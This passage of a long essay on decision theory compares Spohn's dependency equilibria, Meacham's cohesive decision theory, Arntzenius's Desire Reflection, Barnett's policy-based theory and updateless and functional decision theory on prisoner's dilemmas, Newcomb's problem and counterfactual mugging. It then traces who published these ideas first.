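Arntzenius's ban on foreseeable regret doesn't help near-copies to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ann and Bob both defect, Ann may wish that Bob had cooperated, but she doesn't wish that *she* had, because by causal reasoning she would have been cooperating alone and got 0.

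### Dependency equilibria

Spohn gives up the assumption that the players' acts are uncorrelated because he was troubled by the repeated game. Suppose fully rational players know that they will play exactly a hundred rounds. In the last round they defect, because there are no later rounds for their choice to affect. They foresee this in round 99, so cooperating there can't earn them anything later, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect in every round. Spohn considers this result an outright refutation of the theory of rationality behind it, and he infers that the mistake must already be present in the single game.

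His alternative is the *dependency equilibrium*, an idea he had first had in 1982 and dismissed as nonsense. Let p be a probability distribution over combinations of acts, which may be correlated in any way. For each of Ann's acts a, p gives the probability p(b | a) that Bob does b if she does a. The conditional expected utility of her act is then

V(a) = Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b)

The distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if every act of Ann's that has positive probability under p has the highest conditional expected utility among her acts, and the same is true for Bob. The probabilities represent what the players believe about one another, not instructions for choosing at random.

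Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* had already allowed correlated acts. A mediator draws a combination of acts at random and tells each player only her own part. The combination is in equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is told to cooperate can always gain 1 by defecting. In Spohn's version, a player who considers a different act also changes her expectations about the other player.

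The definition does not yet cover mutual cooperation. If p makes both players certain to cooperate, defection has probability 0, so p(b | defect) is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by 0. Spohn therefore takes a sequence of distributions that converges to p, each giving every combination of acts a positive probability, and compares the limits of the acts' conditional expected utilities. He counts p as an equilibrium if, for at least one such sequence, these limits are ordered as the definition requires.

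The following distribution, in which ε is a small positive number, provides a suitable sequence for mutual cooperation:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 1 − ε − 2ε² | ε² |
| Ann defects | ε² | ε |

If Ann defects, Bob almost certainly does too. Her conditional expected utilities are

V(cooperate) = 2(1 − ε − 2ε²) / (1 − ε − ε²)

V(defect) = (ε + 3ε²) / (ε + ε²) = (1 + 3ε) / (1 + ε)

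As ε shrinks towards 0, the first approaches 2 and the second approaches 1. The same holds for Bob, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

Other sequences would give a different result. If each player defects with probability ε independently of the other, the value of defecting approaches 3 and that of cooperating approaches 2 as ε approaches 0. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies only because Spohn's definition allows players, though it does not require them, to believe that the other player would match an act they themselves are sure not to do.

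Mutual defection also qualifies, as does every Nash equilibrium. So do many distributions between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In one family of equilibria, each player cooperates with probability x and expects 1 + x from either act. For x = 1/2, the probabilities are 3/8 that both cooperate, 3/8 that both defect, and 1/8 for each mixed outcome. Each player then thinks the other will match her with probability 3/4, the probability at which the evidential agent was indifferent. The players' expected payoffs can also differ. Suppose they are equally likely to both cooperate, to both defect, or to end with Ann defecting while Bob cooperates. Ann then expects 2 from either act, and Bob expects 1.

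In *Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus observe that cooperation would become mandatory if players had to choose an equilibrium that can't be improved for one without harming the other. But they don't defend this requirement in general, and they admit that choosing among equilibria looks like an even more pressing problem for their concept, dependency equilibrium, than for Nash's. In one of their examples, two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they differ. If they believe that whatever one does, the other will do the opposite, both acts are worth 0 to each player. These beliefs form a dependency equilibrium, although the players want exactly the same thing.

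Mathematicians have studied how large the set of equilibria is. Consider a game for two players with two acts each, and an equilibrium in which every act has positive probability. The probabilities of the four pairs of acts must sum to 1, and each player's two acts must be equally good. These conditions give three equations in four unknowns, which usually leaves a curve of solutions. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, call the solution set of a game's equations its Spohn variety, and *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) describes software for computing those equations. The Spohn variety of a typical game has higher dimension than its set of Nash equilibria, which are isolated points. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies an intermediate concept that allows correlations only between players who are linked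 in a given graph.

*Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) compares the limit in Spohn's definition with a slightly stricter treatment of acts with probability 0, under which some Nash equilibria are no longer dependency equilibria.

Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus also revisit the kind of deliberation that Arntzenius took from Skyrms. When players start with uncorrelated beliefs, the process can settle only on a Nash equilibrium. If their beliefs can be correlated and they compare conditional expected utilities, it can settle on other dependency equilibria, if it settles at all. Arntzenius's result therefore depends heavily on his assumption that players see no correlation between their acts.

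### What could correlate the prisoners

Dependency equilibria seem to require a causal loop, in which Ann's act influences Bob's and his influences hers. Spohn rejects such loops. As in his treatment of Newcomb's problem, he uses a reflexive graph, which shows the decisions behind the acts:

```
Ann's decision ←→ Bob's decision
      ↓                 ↓
  Ann's act         Bob's act
```

Spohn thinks of each prisoner's decision as a state of mind that lasts for some time, so the two decisions can influence each other before either prisoner acts. The acts don't affect each other, but they are correlated because the decisions behind them are "entangled". Spohn agrees that both prisoners should defect if their decisions don't influence each other.

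Partners in crime could plausibly have such a link. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus suggest that a long career together gives two criminals many chances to form entangled beliefs, which they needn't abandon when the police separate them. Strangers have no such history. But in the 2003 paper, Spohn says that full rationality demands cooperation in every situation like the prisoner's dilemma, even if the players can't communicate. He relies on their common belief that both are rational.

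Spohn's appeal to shared rationality is hard to reconcile with his criticism of a simpler argument for cooperation. According to the *mirror principle*, defended by Lawrence Davis and Roy Sorensen, people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Ann and Bob will therefore either both cooperate or both defect, and they should choose the better of the two. Spohn accepts the conclusion but finds the argument too quick, because two players who both defect also satisfy the principle. His own argument has the same weakness. If rationality required defection, rational players would be just as similar, so their similarity can't establish what rationality requires.

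Spohn raises another objection himself, in a dialogue between a defender of his view and a spokesman for the "opposing wisdom". The objection is that a prisoner who finds her decision entangled with her partner's is free to break the link by reconsidering and defecting, which would get her 3 instead of 2. Her partner can do the same, so the link won't last. The defender calls this the hardest question. In the toxin puzzle, someone who isn't fully decided by midnight loses the $10,000, whereas a prisoner who breaks her commitment harms her partner but apparently not herself.

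The defender replies by asking why there couldn't be joint commitments that it is individually irrational to violate. This reply describes what the theory needs, but it doesn't identify anything the prisoner loses by defecting. The defender then makes the weaker claim that players *may* see their decisions as entangled, and that cooperation is rational if they do. Spohn thinks this stops the backward reasoning in the repeated game, because players can no longer be sure that a rational person would defect in the last round.

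The theory is more convincing for near-identical agents, whose decisions may have a common cause in whatever made them alike. But a common cause behind the decisions gives the situation the structure Eells described, and Spohn agreed that a person in that structure should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. His argument requires the decisions themselves to influence each other, and two near-copies who have never been in contact don't meet that condition, however reliably they match.

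### One assignment for all agents

Meacham proposes a more direct way to coordinate different people. In a note to *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham extends cohesive decision theory, under which an agent follows the strategy that looked best by her initial credences. A *global comprehensive strategy* assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. The agent ranks these assignments by

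GCoEU(GCS) = Σ cr(oupᵢ) · [ Σ oupᵢ(w : GCS) · u(w) ]

This has the form of his second formula, but each oupᵢ is a candidate for the objective ur-prior, weighted by the agent's credence that it is the right one. Because the prior is objective, Meacham does not have to decide whose initial credences to use. The agent then performs the act that the best assignment gives *her*.

Meacham doesn't test this formula on a prisoner's dilemma. The calculations that follow are an application of it, not results of his. He keeps the symbol u from his earlier formula, where it stood for the agent's own current utilities, so Ann and Bob may rank the same assignments differently. Considering only what the assignments prescribe for this game, they score them as follows:

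| Assignment | Ann's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Ann defects, Bob cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Ann cooperates, Bob defects | 0 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

Ann's favourite assignment has her defect while Bob cooperates, and Bob's has him defect while she cooperates. Each follows their own part of their favourite, so both defect. Neither assignment is carried out in full, and they get 1 each.

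The problem remains even if Ann and Bob are nearly identical. An assignment already specifies what Bob does, so his similarity to Ann provides no further evidence about his act. She can rank "I defect, my near-copy cooperates" first even if they almost never choose differently. Exact copies face the same problem if they count as separate agents and each knows which one she is.

The problem disappears if everyone ranks outcomes by the same utilities and has the same credences about the ur-prior. Suppose Ann and Bob both want the highest total. They then score mutual cooperation at 4, each outcome where only one cooperates at 3, and mutual defection at 2, so both choose the first assignment and cooperate. Complete agreement isn't necessary. If each values the other's payoff at a fraction w of their own, Ann scores mutual cooperation at 2 + 2w and defecting alone at 3, so she cooperates if w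 is above 1/2.

With these payoffs, however, such people don't need the global formula. Once w is above 1/2, cooperating is better for Ann whatever Bob does, so ordinary causal decision theory recommends it too. The formula matters more in the game of "high" and "low". Two causal agents who each expect the other to choose "low" will choose it and get 1, while two agents who follow the global rule both rank "everyone chooses high" first and get 2. If two assignments tied for first place, the agents following the global rule would also need a shared way to break the tie.

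For selfish near-copies, Meacham's original rule does better than its global extension. Under the evidential version, Ann ranks only her *own* strategies. If, by her initial credences, her cooperating is 99% reliable evidence that Bob cooperates, and her defecting is equally reliable evidence that he defects, then cooperating again scores 1.98 and defecting 1.02, so she cooperates. She defects with strangers whose strategies are uncorrelated with hers by those credences, because she then lacks this reason to cooperate.

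Meacham's evidential version differs from ordinary evidential decision theory if Ann learns Bob's choice before she acts. If she learns that he cooperated, ordinary evidential reasoning gives her 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating. Meacham's version can still have her cooperate, if her initial credences made a strategy of cooperating after such news good enough evidence that Bob would cooperate.

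Under the causal version, near-copies such as Ann and Bob defect unless Ann's strategy can influence Bob's. It could do so if someone made Bob by copying her, and if her initial credences date from before the copying.

### Exact copies

Dai's updateless theory handles exact copies without estimating how well they match. Suppose Ann and Bob run the same algorithm S and receive the same input X. The world-program then calls S(X) twice and must get the same output both times. If S(X) is "cooperate", each copy gets 2, and if it is "defect", each gets 1. One copy can't cooperate while the other defects, so S returns "cooperate". The result is the same whether S counts one copy's payoff or both, since the payoffs are equal.

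This argument doesn't extend to strangers. If Ann's algorithm has no bearing on the output of Bob's, defecting is better by 1, as it was under the other theories. Near-copies fall between these cases, and Dai leaves the agent to judge how closely two similar programs are connected by using its "mathematical intuition", which he doesn't explain.

Exact copies can act differently if their inputs differ, as Dai's numbered copies did. Under UDT 1.1, the copies share a utility function. If it adds both payoffs, mutual cooperation scores 4 and the mappings where only one cooperates score 3, so both cooperate. If it counts only copy 1's payoff, the best mapping is "1 defects, 2 cooperates". Copy 2 evaluates outcomes by the same function, so she cooperates and gets nothing. Under Meacham's global rule, a selfish second player would rank the assignments by her own payoff and defect.

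## Part-by-part comparison with updateless decision theory

A rule for choosing must specify what the agent chooses, which probabilities she uses to rank her options, and what she takes her choice to control. UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that ranks whole plans, is unusual on all three points. Under Meacham's rule, the agent also chooses a plan and ranks plans by her prior probabilities. Spohn's theory partly agrees with UDT 1.1 about what the choice controls, and Arntzenius's theory differs from it on all three points.

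| Rule | What the agent chooses | Probabilities that rank the options | What she takes her choice to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 | A map from observations to acts | Her prior | The output of a computation, wherever anything runs or predicts it |
| Meacham, evidential | A comprehensive strategy | Her initial credences | Whatever the strategy is evidence about |
| Meacham, causal | A comprehensive strategy | Her initial credences | Whatever the strategy can influence |
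| Spohn | A decision, which may settle one act or several | Her current credences, except any about the acts she is deciding on | The effects of the decision, which can include a prediction |
| Arntzenius | Her credences in her own acts | Her current credences | The effects of the acts |

None of the three philosophers discusses counterfactual mugging, the game in which Omega tosses a coin, asks for $100 on tails, and on heads pays $10,000 to anyone it expects would have paid on tails. In the table of verdicts, "implied" means that the answer follows from the philosopher's rule but the philosopher does not state it.

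| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million in view | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 | One box | One box (implied) | Pay |
| Meacham, evidential | One box (implied) | One box | Pay (implied) |
| Meacham, causal | One box if her initial credences predate the prediction, otherwise both (implied) | The same (implied) | Pay if her initial credences predate Omega's forecast, otherwise refuse (implied) |
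| Spohn | One box if she decided before the prediction, otherwise both | One box if an early decision already covered this sight, otherwise both (implied) | Pay if an early decision settled the whole plan and she does not decide again, otherwise refuse (implied) |
| Arntzenius | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse (implied) |

### Meacham: the same plan and the same prior

The formulas for UDT 1.1 and for Meacham's rule have the same shape:

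UDT 1.1: EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Meacham: CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

Meacham's possible worlds w correspond to Dai's histories E, the strategy CS to the mapping f, and the initial credences ic to Dai's "mathematical intuition" M. Under either formula, the agent can rank every strategy or mapping once, before any evidence arrives, and then just look up what to do. McAllister notes that an algorithm that remembers its best mapping never has to calculate another expected utility.

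Kollin, who posts on LessWrong as SMK, concluded that the causal version of Meacham's theory is basically updateless causal decision theory and the evidential version is basically updateless evidential decision theory. Dai agreed that the theories seem equivalent. Kollin does not say the same of McClennen's resolute choice, which is much more permissive. It requires an agent to keep preferring the plan she preferred at the start, but does not require her to select that plan by maximising expected utility under her prior.

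The judgment fits Meacham's first formula better than the second. The second uses only the agent's current attitudes, so new evidence about her own past or a change in her desires can reorder the strategies. It agrees with the formula above only for an agent who remembers how she started and still has the same desires.

If the agent initially gave heads a probability of 1/2 and considered Omega reliable, then on the evidential version a strategy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 and a strategy of refusing has an expected value of $0. These are the same values an updateless agent would assign.

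The causal version also depends on when Omega made its forecast. If Omega examined her after the date of her initial credences, her strategy can influence the forecast, and paying again scores $4,950. Suppose instead that Omega made its forecast before she was born, and let g be her initial credence that it expected her to pay. Then:

Pay: 0.5 · g · 10,000 − 0.5 · 100 = 5,000g − 50

Refuse: 0.5 · g · 10,000 = 5,000g

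Refusing is better by $50 whatever g is. The date of the toss makes no difference, as long as her initial credences leave the result open. A follower of the causal version could therefore pay because of a coin that fell a century ago, if Omega first examined her last week, and refuse because of a coin that fell this morning, if Omega made its forecast before she was born. UDT 1.1 recommends paying in both cases, because the forecast depends on the output of her algorithm and not on anything that happened in her lifetime.

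### Different inputs, and no computation

Meacham's strategies and Dai's plans take different inputs. The Alignment Forum's topic page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the best algorithm as the best mapping from observations to actions. In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the observation is a string of bits that contains all the agent's memories and sensory data. Meacham's comprehensive strategies instead take the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts.

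Usually this comes to the same thing. An agent who sees a million dollars in a box becomes certain that the box is full, so a strategy based on her certainty can prescribe the same act as one of Dai's plans, which are based on what she sees. The results differ if she draws the wrong conclusion. In the version of the game in which the predictor fills the large box for anyone who would take only that box on seeing it full, the best plan is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Suppose the large box is full, but a sudden delusion that the predictor did not foresee makes the agent certain that it is empty. Dai's plan assigns "take one" to what she sees, so she gets $1,000,000. Meacham's strategy assigns "take both" to what she believes, so she gets $1,001,000. Her mistake earns her an extra $1,000 here, but in other games it would lose her money.

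Meacham's comprehensive strategies take the agent's utilities as part of their input, which matters if her desires change. Such a strategy specifies, for example, what she should do if she comes to care only about money. Dai's U, by contrast, is a fixed ranking of histories. A change in her desires can be an event in those histories, or something she remembers, but it does not change the ranking.

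Comprehensive strategies are also far larger than the plans in updateless decision theory. Even if the only open question is whether a box is full, the agent's credence could be any number between 0 and 1, and a strategy needs an entry for each. A plan for an algorithm that receives 20 bits has only 1,048,576 entries. The difference in size has little effect on the advice, since only the entries for situations the agent might face can affect a strategy's score.

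A more important difference is that Meacham's agent is a person who follows a strategy, while Dai's is an algorithm. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the algorithm returns the same output everywhere it is run. *Another attempt to explain UDT* uses this to justify paying Omega, because the decision logically affects both the heads and tails universes, which have equal weight. Meacham's formula has no such link. On the evidential version, his agent's strategy bears on a copy or a predictor only if the two are correlated in her initial credences. On the causal version, it does so only if the strategy can influence the copy or predictor. When another commenter took Meacham's theory to be the original updateless theory, Dai replied that it lacks this view of the agent as an algorithm.

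The evidential version can often make up for the gap. If the agent starts out certain that a twin runs the same program, she will treat the two outputs as perfectly correlated and reason much as Dai's agent does.

Meacham's proposal and updateless decision theory can lead to different choices when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Suppose Omega looks up a distant digit of pi instead of tossing a coin, counting even as heads and odd as tails, and the digit is odd. Meacham uses a probability function over possible worlds, and the digit is odd in all of them, so even an agent with no evidence has credence 1 in tails. A strategy of paying therefore scores −$100, and she keeps her money. Dai's M can assign odd and even a probability of 1/2 each if it represents an agent that hasn't yet worked out the digit, and paying is then worth $4,950. But this requires specifying which calculations the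 agent should treat as not yet done, which Dai left open.

### Spohn's decision and the output of a computation

Writers on the Alignment Forum object that causal decision theory treats the agent's decision as if nothing caused it. Spohn's ordinary decision graphs do this too, since no arrow leads into an act. His reflexive graphs add the missing cause. Timeless and functional decision theory also include a source of the act that can explain an accurate prediction, so the graphs for Newcomb's problem look alike. In each, a common source has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction.

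However, the arrow to the prediction starts from a decision in Spohn's graph and from a computation in functional decision theory. For Spohn, a decision is a state of one person's mind, so it begins at some moment and can influence only what happens later. The output of a computation has no date, just as the sum of 5 and 7 was 12 before anyone built a calculator. If a predictor worked out before the agent's birth what her algorithm would return, functional decision theory still has an arrow from the computation to the prediction, but Spohn's graph cannot have one from her decision.

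Barnett uses two cases to distinguish a shared cause from a shared computation. In his policy-based causal decision theory, the agent's *policy* is the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements its decision procedure, such as its source code.

In one case, a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build a machine that runs it. The machines then play a prisoner's dilemma against each other with Ann and Bob's payoffs. What the professor writes determines what both machines do. A machine that follows Barnett's theory therefore compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

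In the other case, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to design the same agent. This instruction does not implement any algorithm, so each machine's policy begins with its own student's design and has no influence on the other machine. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other machine does, so each machine defects.

Under functional decision theory, the machines cooperate in both cases because one computation produces both acts. Under Spohn's theory, they defect in both cases, as long as they have had no contact. The writing on the whiteboard cannot be anyone's decision, because a whiteboard has no beliefs or desires. The writing is an obscure earlier cause of two separate decisions, and Spohn agrees with Eells that such a cause gives an agent no reason to act on the correlation. A decision therefore controls less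 than a policy, which in turn controls less than a computation's output.

Barnett suspects that his theory is equivalent to Spohn's. He adds that the two might differ on cases like counterfactual mugging, because he cannot tell from Spohn's paper what Spohn would say about such cases.

### Whether Spohn's agent pays Omega

Suppose the agent first hears of Omega's game after the coin has landed tails. Spohn requires a reflexive model to represent her at the time of the model's first decision, and to give probability 1 to her state of mind at that time. By then she knows that the coin landed tails, so paying is worth −$100.

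In Newcomb's problem, if Spohn's agent discovers that she was committed to one box all along, she gains evidence that she will get the million. A similar discovery has no value here. If she finds that she was always committed to paying, she learns that she would have received $10,000 on heads, but she already knows that the coin did not land heads. Given her present credences, paying loses $100 no matter how long ago she committed to it.

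An agent who hears about the game before the toss is in a better position, provided that Omega has not yet examined her. Spohn allows a single decision to settle a whole course of action. She might therefore decide now what she will do if Omega asks for the money:

```
           ┌→ response if asked → −$100 on tails if she pays
decision ──┤
           └→ Omega's forecast  → +$10,000 on heads if it expects payment
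```

Deciding to pay is worth $4,950 and deciding to refuse is worth $0, so she decides to pay. If the coin lands tails, she hands over the money without reconsidering, as she would drink the toxin at noon.

But this graph treats "pay if asked" as one act that nothing after the decision can affect. The agent will in fact see the coin before she pays or refuses. Spohn's definition of a reflexive graph doesn't allow an arrow from the coin to her payment, because the only direct cause of an act is a decision. If she wants the graph to show her responding to the coin, she has to add another decision that comes after the toss:

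```
coin → later decision → payment
```

The procedure Spohn sketches for such graphs starts with the later decision. After tails, refusing is better by $100. Spohn also has the agent give probability 0 to any act that would be irrational in the situation where she would do it, so before the toss she is certain that she will refuse. Omega foresees this too, so the game is worth nothing to her.

The game is worth $4,950 if she leaves out the later decision and $0 if she includes it. Spohn defines being decided so that an agent who expects to decide again has not yet decided. This clarifies what an early decision requires, but not whether she should make one or wait for the coin. Settling that would take a rule for agents who foresee several decisions, which Spohn leaves open. He later suggests that people usually judge better after learning something, which points towards waiting, and so towards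 refusing.

An updateless agent follows the plan that was best according to her prior, even if she hadn't considered the plan or heard about the game before the coin landed.

### Arntzenius: deferring in the opposite direction

Arntzenius's agent refuses to pay. Let x be her credence, after tails, that she will pay. The status quo is worth −100x dollars and refusing is worth $0, so she keeps lowering x until she is certain that she will refuse. She has no plan to compare this with, and her only credences are her current ones.

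Arntzenius's theory looks similar to updateless decision theory because Desire Reflection requires an agent's present values to match the ones she expects to have later. This requirement is an equation, so an agent whose present and future values disagree could satisfy it by changing either.

In Arntzenius's example, Mary will see inside both boxes before she chooses. By her evidential values, she prefers taking one box by 7 before she looks, but prefers taking both by 1 afterwards.

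Arntzenius would correct Mary's earlier values, so that she prefers both boxes by 1 throughout. An updateless Mary instead corrects her later values. She values the plan of taking one box at 9 and the plan of taking both at 2, and she keeps these values after looking, so the average of her future values for each plan equals her present value. Neither Mary reverses her preference, but Arntzenius's Mary takes both boxes and the updateless Mary takes one.

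Desire Reflection requires an agent to defer to her better-informed future self, whereas updateless decision theory requires her to keep following an earlier plan.

In one of his arguments for consistency, Arntzenius imagines a customer who will get orange juice from a stand each morning unless she pays to change the order. Today she would pay 10 cents to get coffee instead in two days. Tomorrow she will want the juice again and pay 10 cents to switch back. She ends up with the juice she would have had anyway, and the merchant ends up with 20 cents. A customer who sees this coming could refuse the first switch, but Arntzenius still finds such predictable changes in desire deeply worrying. She could remove the problem either by not wanting the coffee today or by still wanting it tomorrow, and the argument supports both remedies equally.

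For the direction, Arntzenius relies on his comparison with a friend who has more information and wants the same things. An updateless agent refuses the friend's advice because she takes into account that the predictor leaves the box empty for people who will take both once they have looked. Arntzenius would reply that the predictor has already acted by the time the friend speaks. He and the updateless agent agree about what each disposition earns but disagree about whether that still matters by then.

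Desire Reflection allows an agent to plan on paying Omega. Suppose Omega makes its forecast only after heads. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth $4,950, which is the average of its value after heads ($10,000) and after tails (−$100). An agent who favours paying before the toss and refuses after tails therefore satisfies the principle. She is like a gambler who regrets a good bet after losing it, because before the toss she could foresee only an even chance of regret. Mary's case is different because either thing she might see would turn her against taking one box.

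LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* nevertheless calls causal and evidential decision theory dynamically inconsistent about this game, because their followers refuse to pay Omega when the time comes but would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. Kollin disputed a similar charge elsewhere on the site. An agent who makes sophisticated choices predicts that she will refuse after tails, so she never counts paying among the plans open to her, and she abandons no plan when she refuses. The person Kollin was answering explained that by instability they had meant that such an agent would gain from being able to commit herself. Kollin replied that this sounded question-begging.

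Kollin is right that consistency alone cannot show that an agent should pay. Sophisticated and updateless agents are both consistent, though before the toss the game is worth $0 to the sophisticated agent and $4,950 to the updateless one. Anyone who argues for paying has to explain why that difference should still count after the coin has landed tails.

### Joining Spohn's graphs to Meacham's rule

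Spohn's theory lacks a rule for comparing plans by earlier credences, and Meacham's causal version lacks a decision that can cause a prediction. Kollin proposed that a version of Meacham's theory built on Spohn's causal decision theory would basically be the causal form of updateless or functional decision theory. Kollin does not work this out, but Spohn's idea could fit into Meacham's formula if the agent reads "w : CS" as how likely the world w would be if she had decided early on to follow strategy CS. Whatever that decision would have caused then varies with the strategy, and everything else stays fixed.

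Spohn's graphs would need one change, which is to let an act depend on both the early decision and what the agent has learned since. Otherwise the agent could not decide on a strategy that responds to evidence.

On this reading, the agent takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and pays Omega after tails, provided the early decision could have influenced the predictor. She also smokes in the story where a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, since a different decision would not have given her different genes. Functional decision theory recommends the same choices in all these cases. On this point, the combination is closer to functional decision theory than the evidential version of Meacham's rule is, since that version can recommend not smoking.

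Barnett's theory is close to this combination, and it shows why the combination needs both halves. He considers a form of Omega's game in which a benefactor asks for $5 after tails and would have given $1,000,000 on heads. The agent's policy comes before the toss. When she works out what a policy of paying would lead to, she can either hold the coin at tails, since she has seen it, or let it land either way:

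Coin held at tails: −$5

Coin left open: 0.5 · (−5) + 0.5 · 1,000,000 = $499,997.50

Refusing is worth $0 on both calculations. So with the same graph and the same intervention, whether she should refuse depends on whether she uses what she has seen. A better account of what her choice causes is not enough to determine what she should do, because she also has to decide which credences to use.

In the benefactor's case, Barnett has the agent ignore everything that happened between the policy and the act, so she pays. He admits that he sees no compelling argument for this in that case, and argues instead from one of Derek Parfit's, in which a stranded traveller who cannot lie convincingly promises to reward a driver once they reach her home. If she were going to reason from the fact that she was already safe, she would not pay, and the driver would see this and leave her in the desert. Parfit's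 case supports keeping such promises, but it gives weaker support for paying the benefactor. A traveller who pays is alive because she is someone who pays, while the person who gives up $5 after tails gets nothing for it.

Barnett also criticises Meacham's use of ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have without any evidence, because they discard information that may be relevant. His own agent discards less. If the coin landed tails before anyone wrote her source code, the toss did not happen between the policy and the act, so Barnett's rule lets her use the result and she refuses to pay. With ur-priors she would ignore even that result and pay, as long as the benefactor's forecast depended on her code.

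The combination departs from functional decision theory when a predictor or a copy matches the agent for reasons her decision did not cause. If the predictor acted before she was born, she takes both boxes. If two students independently design the same machine, the machines defect. The difference is sometimes an advantage, as in the case of the long-dead predictor and the bomb, where she pays $100 and lives. Under functional decision theory, she would take the box with the bomb in it.

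Barnett's policies extend the combination a little further than Spohn's decisions do, as his dispute with Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein shows. In the disputed case, a researcher has a copy of an AI agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 each unless the agent pays him $100 to remove it, and he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he obtains the code, the agent has one chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

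Soares and Fallenstein argued that even a causal agent that chooses policies would leave itself unchanged, because it cannot influence a copy that the researcher already has. If p is the probability that the researcher releases the virus, the agent expects to lose $150p if it rewrites itself and $100p if it doesn't. Barnett answered that the agent's policy is the original source code, which caused both the copy and the agent's present behaviour. If the agent's policy were to refuse, the researcher would have foreseen this and not released the virus.

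Barnett's answer works because source code exists before anyone copies it. Spohn's agent could give the same answer only if she had already decided to refuse by the time the researcher copied the code. So to bring the combination closer to functional decision theory, one has to replace the decision with something that exists earlier and need not be a state of mind. Barnett sees a problem with this for humans. If the gene in the smoking story counted as part of a person's policy, she would seem to control whether she gets cancer, and she would have to give up smoking. He thinks the gene merely influences the policy, but he finds the general distinction between influencing a policy and being part of it "worryingly arbitrary".

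## Who published what first, and what was later acknowledged

Both parts of that combination had been written down before Dai posted his theory in August 2009. Spohn had treated a decision as the cause of both the act and the prediction, and Meacham had ranked whole strategies by initial credences. The documents suggest that neither man drew on LessWrong, and that Dai didn't draw on either of them.

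### The order of the documents

The dates for Dai and LessWrong come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*.

| Date | Philosophers | Dai and LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Spohn gives a talk in April and publishes his paper on dependency equilibria | |
| 29 March 2006 | | Dai emails a forerunner of his theory to a mailing list |
| 9 February 2007 | Arntzenius deposits a preprint of *No Regrets* | |
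| 2008 | *No Regrets* appears in print; a journal receives Meacham's paper | |
| February 2009 | | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
| 19 March 2009 | | Nesov posts counterfactual mugging |
| 20 May 2009 | Meacham dates a draft that contains his rule | |
| 13 August 2009 | | Dai posts the first version of his theory |
| 18 February 2010 | | Dai posts UDT 1.1 |
| 2010 | Meacham's paper appears in print | |
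| October 2011 | Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* appears online, and in print in 2012 | |

Arntzenius deposited his preprint two years before LessWrong existed, so he can't have taken any ideas from the site. Dai had little to take from Arntzenius either, because their theories have little in common.

Spohn's best-known article came out two years after Dai's post, so the dates alone don't rule out influence, but by then he had been developing the argument for eight years. The article builds on his own earlier work, Pearl's causal graphs and Eells's common cause, and it doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging.

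Meacham's case is closer. Kollin has pointed out that, according to the published article, the journal received it in 2008, before LessWrong existed. Authors often revise a paper after submitting it, so the rule may not have been in that manuscript. The draft of May 2009 is better evidence, because it states the rule in full, under its old name "committal", 85 days before Dai's post. The draft cites nothing from LessWrong. It credits Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen with similar rules and thanks Arntzenius for comments. Nesov's puzzle was two months old by then, but the draft doesn't use it, and Nesov offered no theory with it.

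A mistake in Dai's first version suggests that he hadn't seen Meacham's draft. That version chose an output for one input at a time, which he wouldn't have done if he had started from Meacham's formula. He corrected the mistake only in February 2010, nine months after Meacham's draft.

In 2006 Dai sent an email with the subject line "proper behavior for a mathematical substructure", which he later described as a "proto-UDT". It is older than Arntzenius's preprint and Meacham's draft, but not as old as Spohn's paper. Dai has also pointed to a message from July 2002 in which Hal Finney came close to some of the ideas behind timeless decision theory. If informal messages count, parts of the LessWrong theories are about as old as Spohn's published argument. Among full statements of a rule, Meacham's was the first to rank plans by the prior, and Dai's was the first to combine this with the idea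 that a choice settles the output of a computation.

### How the later papers cite the philosophers

Most of the formal papers on these theories came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. These papers acknowledge Meacham and Spohn but discuss them only briefly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) already lists both men's articles in its references.

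Two papers introduced functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. Soares and Levinstein presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* at a philosophy workshop in Seattle that May. They describe FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory and credit Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier with "related ideas". Yudkowsky and Soares posted *Functional Decision Theory* in October, though MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, says they drafted it before the workshop paper. They say that Spohn, Meacham, Dai, Gauthier and others had explored "ideas reminiscent of FDT", and they claim as their own contribution a single simple rule that does well across the whole range of problems. Neither acknowledgement names Arntzenius, which is reasonable, because his theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

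MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the workshop paper. The journal published it in May 2020, with Levinstein now listed before Soares (Levinstein and Soares 2020). An anonymised manuscript of the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* still mentions Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier in one sentence.

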